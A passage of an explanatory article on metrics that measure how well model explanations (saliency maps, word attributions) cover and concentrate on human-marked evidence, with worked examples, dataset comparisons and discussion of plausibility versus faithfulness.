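# Metrics for whether model explanations cover and concentrate on the evidence people consider relevant

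## Comparing a model's explanation with the evidence people mark

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A modern image classifier or language model computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out the reason for a single answer by reading those numbers. Researchers usually rely instead on an attribution, which scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a time step in a sensor recording, by its importance to the output. When the scores are laid over an image, they form a heat map called a saliency map.

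*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning a few individual examples that looked reasonable. A more systematic check is to have people mark the parts of the input that justify the right answer, and then calculate how well the attribution agrees with the marks.

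### Attributions and human evidence

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, defines a feature attribution as a vector, typically with one entry per input feature, that gives each feature's relevance to the prediction. Entries can be positive or negative, and some methods output a yes or no for each feature instead of a graded score. In text, the features are usually words. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fake-news detector whose explanations highlight words and give each a weight. A larger weight means the word made a "fake" verdict more likely.

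Three attribution methods come up often. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients of a target, such as the class "dog", at the final convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse map of the regions that mattered. Integrated Gradients scores each feature by its contribution relative to a baseline input, such as a blank image, and the scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and the baseline. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on many altered copies of the input, and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. Different methods can give conflicting attributions for the same model and input, which is one reason to want a way to rank them.

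In language research, the passages that people mark as evidence are called rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the snippets that support the correct output. One contains 2,000 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, with marks on the passages that justify the label. Another contains reports of medical trials, for which the team had doctors do some of the marking. Image researchers often use a less direct method. They take a box or outline that someone drew around an object and treat everything inside it as the evidence, although that person was only marking where the object is.

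The evidence people mark can be correct but incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale sufficient if it contains enough evidence to support the label, and comprehensive if it contains all the supporting evidence. The original marks on the film reviews were not necessarily comprehensive, so the team collected a fuller set for part of the data. When marks are incomplete, an attribution that highlights valid evidence nobody marked will look like a mistake when scored. Annotators also disagree about what to mark. Below, "human evidence" means the parts that people marked as relevant to the right answer.

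### One review, two explanations

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels the review "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit" as negative. People mark four of its ten words as evidence for that label. Two explanation methods each produce an attribution, one narrow (A) and one broad (B).

| Word | Marked by people | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | | 0 | 0.10 |
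| acting | yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| was | | 0 | 0.10 |
| dull | yes | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| and | | 0 | 0.10 |
| flat | yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| throughout | yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| but | | 0 | 0.10 |
| nicely | | 0.10 | 0 |
| lit | | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores in each column add up to 1, so each score is a share of the whole explanation. They measure how much a word mattered, but not which way it pushed the classifier.

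Explanation A omits *acting* and *throughout*, two words that people thought relevant. This is a fault in coverage, which is how much of the human evidence an explanation includes. Explanation B puts a good part of its weight on words like *the* and *was*, which carry no opinion about the film. This is a fault in concentration, which is how much of an explanation falls on the human evidence. An explanation can do well on either and badly on the other, so we can't say whether A or B is better until we know which property we care about and how to measure each.

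Real models produce both kinds of mismatch. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) compared attributions with boxes drawn around objects in photographs. In two of their examples, the model correctly classified a tractor and a streetcar. The tractor's box contained the whole machine, but the attribution fell mainly on a tyre, so concentration was good but coverage was poor. For the streetcar, the attribution included the tracks as well as the vehicle, giving good coverage but poor concentration.

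Papers use the word "coverage" in different ways. Boggust and colleagues use it for both quantities. Their "Ground Truth Coverage" is coverage in the sense above, and their "Saliency Coverage" is concentration. They liken the first to recall and the second to precision, the standard machine learning names for these two ideas. Dembinsky and colleagues also list a property named "Coverage", but they use it to mean that a method can explain every input, which doesn't involve human evidence.

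### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose the film-review classifier had learned to label any review containing the word *but* as negative. An accurate explanation would then put all of its weight on *but*. Because people did not mark *but*, this explanation would score worse on coverage and concentration than either A or B, even though A gives *but* no weight and B gives it only a tenth.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction was correct or the explanation is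 faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a made-up example to show that an explanation can be plausible and useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. A system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are designed to have no connection to how the model reached its answers. In another example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would do harm here, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest it may be the worst possible outcome.

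Coverage and concentration measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness when they are calculated against evidence that people mark. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human labels bring in people's prior views about what the model *should* do, while a test of faithfulness has to work for wrong predictions as well as correct ones. DeYoung and colleagues, who built their benchmark around human rationales, agree that matching the rationales does not show that the model relied on them.

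The scores measure even plausibility only indirectly. The annotators marked the input, usually without seeing any explanation, so nobody has judged whether A or B is convincing. The scores use agreement with the annotators' marks as a proxy for that judgement.

Testing faithfulness requires a different experiment. DeYoung and colleagues delete the words that an explanation selects and measure how far the model's confidence in its prediction drops. This requires access to the model but no human-marked evidence. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

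### What people use the scores for

The most obvious use of these metrics is to compare explanation methods. A researcher keeps the model and inputs fixed, runs several methods, and checks which method's attributions agree best with the evidence people marked. Shared datasets make these results comparable between research groups, which was much of the motivation for ERASER, though ERASER does not treat any single metric as decisive.

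Boggust and colleagues worked through a case with one of the inventors of Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that looks for a small set of words sufficient for the model to keep its prediction. The inputs were beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. Most of the word sets were almost entirely inside the marked sentences, and the researcher took this as a sign that the method was picking up meaningful information. The original developers had already computed an equivalent of the concentration score for the same purpose. The researcher acknowledged that this inference assumes that, ideally, the model has learned the right features. The comparison also showed that the single word "beautiful" was sometimes enough for the model to predict a high appearance score, and that some of the human annotations were incomplete or wrong. The researcher had missed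 both when reading through an unsorted file.

People can use the same calculations to check a model. In another of Boggust and colleagues' cases, a dermatologist spent half an hour with a classifier that sorted photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Its balanced accuracy was 0.822 on the validation images. The outline of each lesion served as the human evidence, and the attributions came from LIME. Grouping the images by score revealed many in which the attribution fell on the surrounding skin, or on artefacts that occurred only with benign lesions in that dataset. The dermatologist could accept a few such images, but after seeing so many said, "I would discard the model."

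Poor concentration did not always count against the classifier, though. When the attribution covered the lesion and extended onto nearby skin, the dermatologist was intrigued, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge and the model might have detected something that doctors miss. With only one expert and one classifier, the case is weak evidence of how well this works in general, but it does show that an expert may interpret similar scores in opposite ways.

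A researcher who compares explanation methods counts a low score against the method, and so assumes that the model's reasoning is sound. A dermatologist who checks a classifier counts a low score against the classifier, and so assumes that the explanation method is accurate. Nauta and colleagues repeat a warning that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model's reasoning or in the explanation method, and that people can't tell which by looking at the explanation.

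Developers can also use the marked evidence during training, to push a model towards that evidence as it learns. DeYoung and colleagues trace this back to work from 2007 on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which the training procedure penalised parameter values that disagreed with the marked rationales. Later researchers trained a neural network to pick out the sentences that support a classification, and people preferred the rationales from a version trained with human marks to those from a version trained without them. Nauta and colleagues think the most promising direction for the field is to move from evaluating explanations to building explanation quality into training.

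Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. They are concerned with explanation methods that optimise a quality metric while generating the explanation, but the same problem arises when a developer trains a model to agree with human marks. A high agreement score then shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence of anything else.

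### Where the scores sit among explanation metrics

Agreement with marked evidence is one of many ways to grade an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. They then matched the groups to seven qualities an explanation might have, including plausibility, parsimony (being short and simple) and fidelity (their word for faithfulness). Eighteen groups directly target fidelity, more than any other quality, and plausibility comes second with 12.

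The largest of the review's 41 groups of metrics compares explanations with known evidence and has 119 publications. The second largest, with 75, contains metrics that remove or restore features in the order the explanation ranks them and track the model's response. The median group has five. The review counted papers that proposed a metric and left out those that only reused one, so the 119 publications each proposed some new version of the comparison. These versions include recall and precision, the share of total attribution that falls on the evidence, the overlap between two regions, and the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring feature falls inside the marked area.

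Metrics for the size of an explanation form a separate group, with 51 publications. They cover sparsity, or how few parts carry most of the attribution, and don't need evidence marked by people. Explanation A would score well on such a metric, and would score the same if its 0.70 were assigned to *the* instead of *dull*.

Of the 119 publications, 50 use synthetic data, where the designer decides in advance which features determine the label, for instance by generating pictures whose label follows from the shapes in them. If only one reason for the label is possible by construction, agreement with that reason can be some evidence of fidelity. The other 69 use human marks. For those, Dembinsky and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of plausibility, since a model may have learned a spurious correlation or a valid reason that the annotators did not mark.

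## Whose evidence counts, and for which question

Two people can mark different evidence in the same film review because they disagree about it or because they had different instructions. In both cases, an explanation's coverage and concentration scores change even though the explanation stays the same.

### What a mark means

A box or an outline around a dog shows only where the dog is. A box also includes some background at the corners, which affects the scores.

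Specialists mark the regions in medical scans, but the question they answer can still be where something is. The ChestX-ray14 dataset includes boxes that a radiologist drew around abnormalities in a small subset of its X-rays, and *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compares saliency maps with them. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), radiologists outlined ten conditions after being told which ones each X-ray showed. Each outline therefore marks where a condition appears, given that it is present. Diagnosing the condition may require looking beyond that region. For instance, doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, but an outline of the heart leaves out the rest of the chest.

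With text, the meaning of a mark depends on the instructions given to labellers, which vary a lot. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) compares six datasets. For WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, labellers marked every personal attack. Comments without an attack have few marks or none, because the evidence for "no attack" is that there is nothing to mark. If a comment has no marks, coverage is 0/0. In MultiRC, a reading test, the marks are the two to four sentences a reader needs to answer a question. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, raters scored the sentiment of every phrase but didn't mark evidence. Carton and colleagues derived the evidence with an algorithm that keeps a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it.

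Annotation rules sometimes limit which words people can highlight. In e-SNLI, annotators read two sentences and decided whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators who chose "contradicts" had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, while those who chose "neither" could highlight words only in the second. An explanation therefore gets no credit for highlighting words in the first sentence when the answer is "neither", however reasonable the choice.

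Gaze recordings are different again, because an eye tracker records where viewers look and the viewers mark nothing themselves. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, showed ten students 33 everyday scenes, some containing hazards such as traffic, for ten seconds each. They told the students only that they would later pick the images they liked most and least, so that nobody would deliberately search for risks. If a student looked at a car for a long time, we can tell that it held their attention, but not that they would give it as a reason for calling the scene dangerous. Even when viewers have a question to answer, they may look at several things and reject them before answering, and a gaze map includes the rejected ones.

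### Enough evidence or all of it

In the invented review "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit", either *dull* or *flat* is enough to justify a negative label. An annotator asked to justify the label might mark only *dull*, while one asked to mark all the evidence would mark both words. An explanation's coverage can therefore depend on which annotator marked the review.

| Words the explanation selects | Coverage if the person marked *dull* | Coverage if the person marked *dull* and *flat* |
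|---|---|---|
| *dull* | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| *flat* | 0/1 | 1/2 |
| *dull*, *flat* | 1/1 | 2/2 |

*Flat* alone is a good reason for the label, but an explanation that selects only *flat* scores zero against the first person's marks, the same as one that selects only *the*. Concentration also depends on whose marks are used. An explanation that selects both words has a concentration of 1/2 against the first person's marks and 2/2 against the second's.

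*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) states the two requirements formally. Let X be the whole text, R the marked part, Rᶜ the rest, and Y the label. The marks are sufficient if they predict the label as well as the whole text does:

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

They are comprehensive if the rest of the text leaves more uncertainty about the label than the marks do, by at least some margin h:

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

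Here H measures uncertainty. Marking only *dull* meets the first condition but not the second, because *flat* remains in the rest of the text and still reveals the label. Marking every word would meet both, so the paper adds a third condition, that the marks be few and mostly in continuous stretches.

The difference is large in real data. In the original validation set of film reviews that DeYoung and colleagues used, the marks cover 7.45% of the text, compared with 19.10% in 50 reviews with exhaustive marks. For reports of medical trials, the share was 1.38% with the original marks and 4.47% with exhaustive ones. If the two sets of film reviews are alike, and the sparser marks fall inside the fuller ones, an explanation that selected exactly the full evidence would have a concentration of only about 0.39 against the sparser marks.

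In the trial reports, exhaustive marking produced more passages of roughly the same length as before. In the film reviews, it increased the number of passages per review from about 8 to about 12, but the passages were also about twice as long, so some of the increase may come from more generous highlighting rather than from evidence the first annotators left out. Exhaustive marking is also slow, taking medical professionals an average of 31 minutes per trial report.

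It isn't always clear whether a dataset's marks cover all the relevant text. FEVER, for example, pairs claims with Wikipedia text that supports or refutes them. DeYoung and colleagues list its marks as more or less complete by default. Carton and colleagues don't expect them to be complete, because each is one continuous passage that may omit other relevant text.

### Whether the marks are enough for a model

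Carton and colleagues also tested whether marks that satisfy a person are enough for a model. They trained several kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They ran each on the full text, on the marked words alone, and on the text with the marked words removed, and compared the probabilities it gave to its original prediction:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

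comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words removed))

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both range from 0 to 1, and good marks should score high on both, but human marks often did not. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet in five of the six datasets the human marks were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler classifiers. The marks' comprehensiveness scores for RoBERTa were between 0.3 and 0.5.

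Some low scores arose because annotators didn't mark all the relevant text. One claim in FEVER gave the release year of an album, and the annotator didn't mark the album's title, so sufficiency was 0.005. One WikiAttack comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. That attack was sufficient by itself (1.0), but removing it made almost no difference (0.001) because the other attack was enough for the same prediction. This is the *dull* and *flat* problem in a real dataset, and it arose even though the annotators had instructions to mark every attack.

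Other scores reflected the model more than the marks. A friendly comment with no marks scored 0.971 for sufficiency, because the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the score for an empty input. After this correction, the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input. A drop in probability also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the marked sentences.

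To find out how redundant the marked words were, Carton and colleagues unmarked some at random and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If *dull* and *flat* are marked and *flat* is then unmarked, sufficiency hardly changes because *dull* is still marked, but comprehensiveness falls sharply because *flat* is now in the rest of the text. Likewise, sufficiency dropped slowly and comprehensiveness quickly in the film reviews, the treebank and WikiAttack. The reverse happened in e-SNLI and MultiRC, which suggests that the marked words there depended on one another. Whether people marked just enough evidence or all of it should therefore matter most for tasks like judging sentiment, where many words support the same answer.

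These models are old now, and newer ones may need different words. But the annotator overlooked the second attack, so it would be absent from the annotation whichever model one tested.

### When annotators disagree

People given identical instructions still mark different evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) examined this in two hate-speech datasets. In HateXplain, three annotators labelled each of 20,000 English posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified the label. In HateBRXplain, two experts labelled each of 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not and marked the words that justified the label.

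Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the marks in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain. For the labels, it was 0.42 and 0.75, respectively. HateBRXplain's Portuguese annotators agreed more about whether a comment was offensive than about which words made it offensive.

In one HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words. Four words were marked by all three, six by at least two, and nine by at least one. A model that Muscato and colleagues trained selected exactly the six words marked by at least two annotators, so its scores depend on whose marks we compare it with.

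| Marks used as human evidence | Words marked | Coverage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Second annotator | 8 | 5/8 | 5/6 |
| Third annotator | 5 | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| Majority | 6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Anyone | 9 | 6/9 | 6/6 |

The second annotator labelled the post offensive and was the only one to mark *idiot*, while the other two labelled it hate speech. An insult is a stronger reason to call a post offensive than to call it hate speech, so the three may have been marking evidence for different labels. A majority vote discards *idiot*, whereas weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it gives *idiot* a weight of one third.

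Muscato and colleagues trained models to put their attention (internal weights on the input words) on words that people had marked, and varied how they merged different annotators' marks. They conclude that graded and other softer marks generally do better than a majority vote, but their results are mixed. With one training method, using graded instead of majority marks raised a score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones from 0.753 to 0.798 on HateXplain. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the same change lowered that score from 0.831 to 0.814 and a score for overlap with the marks from 0.716 to 0.429. The best overlap score on HateXplain came from a version trained on randomly sampled words. They also used a single fixed random seed, so I would not choose a way of merging marks on this evidence.

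People still disagree when they judge a finished explanation. Five people used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate explanations of 40 HateXplain posts, partly on whether they would have picked similar words. For one post, a sexist remark about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two raters gave the explanation a 4 for plausibility and the others gave it a 3, a 2 and a 1.

### Human ceilings

If people don't fully agree with one another, we shouldn't expect an explanation to agree fully with any of them. A human ceiling is a more realistic target. We compute it by treating one person's marks as an explanation, scoring them against another person's marks with the same metric, and averaging over pairs of people. We can then divide the explanation's score by that average.

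Muscato and colleagues measured the overlap between annotators by intersection over union (IoU), the number of words both people marked divided by the number that either marked. The average was 0.35 for one dataset and 0.67 for the other. The paper prints the Portuguese dataset's name beside both numbers, but the lower one presumably belongs to the English dataset, HateXplain, where agreement was weaker. If so, an explanation with an average IoU of 0.35 would agree with a HateXplain annotator about as well as another annotator does, while the same score on the Portuguese comments would be about half the human level.

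*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, June 2026) reports its main results as percentages of a ceiling. The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. Twenty-two participants described the scene, and the other 27 chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four image-captioning models on the same two tasks and extracted their attention maps, which show how much weight a model gave each region of the image while it wrote its caption.

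They calculated a rank correlation between each model's map and each participant's gaze map, then averaged over images and participants. The same calculation between pairs of participants gave a human upper bound of 0.272 for the task about a person's attention and 0.248 for describing the scene. The best model scored 0.243 and 0.222, which is 89% of the upper bound on both tasks, though low on a scale that goes up to 1. The weakest model reached 57% and 47% of the upper bound.

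The name "upper bound" is a bit misleading, because a map can score above it. One person's gaze predicts another's only noisily, and averaging over many people removes much of the noise. If every pair of participants' maps correlated at 0.272, the average map of 26 participants would correlate at roughly 0.5 with the map of the 27th. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a person's gaze as well as one other person's gaze does, and a smooth, blurry map may reach that score more easily than a sharp one. The two models with the highest percentages had diffuse maps.

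Raw correlations from different studies are even harder to compare. Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o to predict where people would look in their 33 scenes, and its predictions correlated with human gaze at 0.515. That is about twice the best score in the study by Christian and colleagues, but Wang and Vallejo used a different type of correlation and compared the predictions with a gaze map averaged over ten viewers. We can't tell from the two scores which model's map is closer to human gaze.

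Human ceilings also differ in whether the people being scored helped create the reference. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which makes agreement look higher than it would between two independent annotators. Saporta and colleagues avoided this by having two radiologists draw the reference outlines and a separate group set the human benchmark. The second group outlined each condition and marked its most representative point.

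That study, published in 2022, tested seven saliency methods on the ten chest conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU with the reference outlines was 26.6% below that of the benchmark radiologists, and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the points they chose. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. The comparison excluded X-rays where the classifier had missed the condition, because the radiologists already knew the diagnosis and the classifier had to work it out.

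Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly higher than the radiologists' on two conditions, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For consolidation it was 56.1% higher. The radiologists' IoU measures how closely they match other radiologists, so it is low wherever they draw the edges differently. Grad-CAM's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it located the condition better than an expert could. By the single-point measure, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any condition.

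### Evidence for "dog" and evidence for "husky rather than shih-tzu"

People may also mark different evidence because they are answering different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about an image in two ways. A question can concern a broad group ("Why dog?") or a narrow class ("Why husky?"). It can also concern one answer alone or a contrast between two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). In the paper's example, fur texture could distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog rather than a cat.

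An outline of the dog is the same for all of these questions. Suppose it contains 100 squares of an image, and the fur and eyes that distinguish the husky from a shih-tzu take up 20 of them. An explanation of "husky rather than shih-tzu" that selects exactly those 20 squares has a coverage of 0.2 against the outline. Its coverage would be 1 if people had marked the evidence for that contrast instead. Concentration is 1 in both cases, so marking the whole dog when the question is narrower lowers only the coverage score.

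Gaze depends on the question too. Christian and colleagues averaged the gaze maps within each of their two tasks and found that the averages correlated at 0.658. Some of the gap between 0.658 and 1 comes from having different people in the two groups, but probably not most of it. The Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of averages suggests that the average maps from two groups of this size doing the same task would correlate at roughly 0.9.

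The models that matched human gaze best changed their maps less between the two tasks than people did (correlations of 0.745 and 0.767 between tasks), while the models that matched it less well changed theirs more (about 0.35). A model could therefore score high against human gaze on each task without shifting its attention with the question the way people did.

The questions also differ whenever a classifier is wrong, because people mark the evidence for the right answer. If the classifier calls the dull, flat film review positive, an accurate explanation might select *nicely* and *lit*. Its coverage and concentration would both be zero, because it would show why the classifier chose "positive", while people marked the evidence for "negative".

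## Coverage, or how much of the human evidence an explanation includes

If S is the set of parts that an explanation selects, and G is the set that people marked, then

coverage = |S ∩ G| / |G|

S ∩ G contains the parts that are in both sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of parts in a set.

An attribution with graded scores needs a cut-off before it has a selected set. For the film review "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit", a cut-off that keeps every word scoring at least 0.10 gives these results:

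| | Selected words | Marked words among them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | dull, flat, nicely | dull, flat | 2/4 |
| Explanation B | The, acting, was, dull, and, flat, throughout, but | acting, dull, flat, throughout | 4/4 |

Once the words are selected, their scores don't affect coverage. Explanation A gives *dull* 0.70 and *flat* 0.15, but each adds 0.25 to its coverage. Selecting more words can raise coverage but never lower it, so the four unmarked words that explanation B selects don't reduce its coverage.

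Coverage matters most when leaving something out can cause harm. If an X-ray shows two lesions and the saliency map highlights one, a doctor can't tell from the map whether the classifier took the second into account, and may overlook it. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which systems rated machine translations and explained each rating by scoring the words responsible for errors. A reviser who corrects only the words an explanation highlights will leave every other error in the text. The annotators had to highlight all the words needed to justify their rating and no others, so a word they marked that an explanation leaves out is usually a real omission.

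### Area and separate regions

For images, coverage is usually the share of marked pixels that the explanation selects, so a large region affects the score much more than a small one. The alternative is to count regions. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) report the share of radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays that the explanation covers, counting a box as covered if the explanation selects at least 1% of its pixels. They chose this low threshold because the boxes are coarse and the disease may occupy only a small part of each one.

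The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose an X-ray has one lesion of 990 pixels and another of 10.

| Selected pixels | Share of marked area | Regions covered (1% rule) | Average share of each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 990 of the large lesion, none of the small one | 0.99 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 10 of the large lesion, 1 of the small one | 0.011 | 2/2 | 0.06 |

The first explanation misses a whole lesion and still has nearly perfect area coverage. The second gets a perfect region count with only eleven pixels, which a doctor would hardly notice. Averaging the share selected within each region, as in the last column, weights both lesions equally and gives little credit for a few pixels. A region count with a threshold above 1% is also a reasonable way to check whether an explanation overlooks a lesion.

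Researchers who evaluate software for outlining structures in medical images have the same problem. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) generally advises treating several structures of the same type as separate objects. When structures are very small relative to the pixel size, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends that researchers consider treating the task as object detection, which mainly checks whether the software found each structure. Area is a noisy measure at that size because one pixel is a tenth of a ten-pixel lesion.

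Averages over a dataset can also hide poor performance on small structures. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example with three large structures and one small one across four images. Averaging the two sizes separately shows that performance is much worse on the small structure.

A weakness of counting regions is that the result depends on how annotators divide up the evidence. One annotator may draw a single box around a cluster of spots, while another draws five. If two boxes overlap, a small highlight in the overlap can cover both.

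### Coverage by the highest-ranked parts

Researchers can select the k highest-scoring parts of each input instead of setting a cut-off score. This gives every explanation the same number of selected parts, whatever scale its scores are on. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses this approach for sentiment classifiers and defines recall@k as the share of the marked words that rank among the top k.

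In the film review, A and B both have a recall@2 of 2/4, the highest possible score when four words are marked. At k = 4, A still has 2/4 because the next two words in its ranking, *nicely* and *lit*, aren't marked, while B reaches 4/4. When k is smaller than |G|, the number of marked words, the maximum recall@k is k/|G|, so a low score may only mean that people marked a lot of the text.

With a fixed k, the overall score also depends on how researchers combine results from different inputs. They can pool all the marked words in a dataset, which gives heavily marked texts more influence, or score each text separately and average the scores. Fomicheva and colleagues average over sentences, because an explanation method's word scores aren't necessarily comparable between sentences. They leave out translations that the annotators considered perfect, which have no marked errors to cover. That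 removes about a third of the German–Chinese sentences (499 of 1,410), so the results don't show whether a system highlights errors in translations that have none.

For images, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, use a top-k measure called GT-Cov@K, short for ground-truth coverage. LEMON extends LIME to models that combine images with text or other data. It divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and gives each patch a weight. GT-Cov@K selects the K patches with the largest positive weights and calculates how much of the marked area they contain:

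GT-Cov@K = 100 × (marked area inside the top K patches) / (total marked area)

LEMON was tested on a classifier that takes a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs such as temperature. The human evidence came from ellipses that radiologists drew around abnormalities. With K = 8, the median coverage over 24 cases was 97.2%, and the middle half of the cases fell between 87.3% and 100%. Median coverage was 100% for both atelectasis and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), with five cases each, and 90.4% for the 11 cases of an enlarged heart. In all 24 cases, the classifier gave the condition a probability of at least 0.7 and the radiologist was highly certain of it, so these cases were probably easier than average.

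GT-Cov@K ranks the patches only against one another. In one case of oedema (fluid in the lungs), LEMON gave most of the positive weight to the clinical notes, which already mentioned oedema. The measure would still use the eight highest-ranked patches in the image, however little they contributed to the prediction. Even with high coverage of the ellipse, a reader would learn very little about why the classifier predicted oedema.

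### An even share for each relevant sentence

All of these measures can count a part as included even if its score is tiny. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a stricter measure, attribution coverage (AC), which checks whether each relevant sentence in a prompt receives roughly an equal share of the attribution. If aⱼ is the attribution to sentence j, its share of the whole prompt's attribution is

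rⱼ = aⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ

With |G| relevant sentences, an even share is 1/|G|. A sentence counts as covered if its share is between half and one and a half times that amount:

AC = (number of sentences j in G with 0.5/|G| ≤ rⱼ ≤ 1.5/|G|) / |G|

The film review has four marked words, so the even share is 0.25 and the permitted range is 0.125 to 0.375. Explanation B gives each marked word 0.15, so its AC is 4/4. Explanation A has an AC of only 1/4 because it gives nothing to *acting* and *throughout*, and its 0.70 for *dull* is above the range.

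The upper limit can make AC zero even when all of the attribution is on relevant text. This happens if four relevant sentences receive 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, because every share is outside the range. Walker and Ewetz say a score of zero means that the explanation missed every relevant sentence, which is wrong here. Giving a sentence more than an even share may also be justified, for example when it states two of the three numbers in a problem.

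They used AC to test CAGE, an attribution method, on school-level mathematics questions. A language model often writes several intermediate sentences before its final answer, and many attribution methods measure only the prompt's direct influence on that answer. CAGE also follows influence through the intermediate sentences. If the first sentence of the prompt led the model to write a subtotal, and the subtotal led to the answer, CAGE gives that first sentence some of the credit.

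The questions came from two existing datasets. Walker and Ewetz kept those with at least three sentences and inserted distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." They treated every original sentence as relevant, so the evidence came from the design of the test and nobody marked it by hand. They then ran five attribution methods on four language models, with and without CAGE, using 250 or 500 questions per test. Averaged over the four models, the AC scores were:

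| Attribution method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent (replaces text with another model's predictions) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Perturbation (removes one sentence at a time) | 0.23 | 0.43 |

CAGE scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%. The improvement averaged about 87% for the last two methods in the table and about 9% for the other three. Even with CAGE, the highest score for any model and method was 0.635.

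### Redundant evidence

Each number in a mathematics question is usually needed for the answer, so an explanation that leaves one out is faulty. In the film review, *dull* is enough to justify the label, but an explanation that selects only *dull* has a coverage of 1/4.

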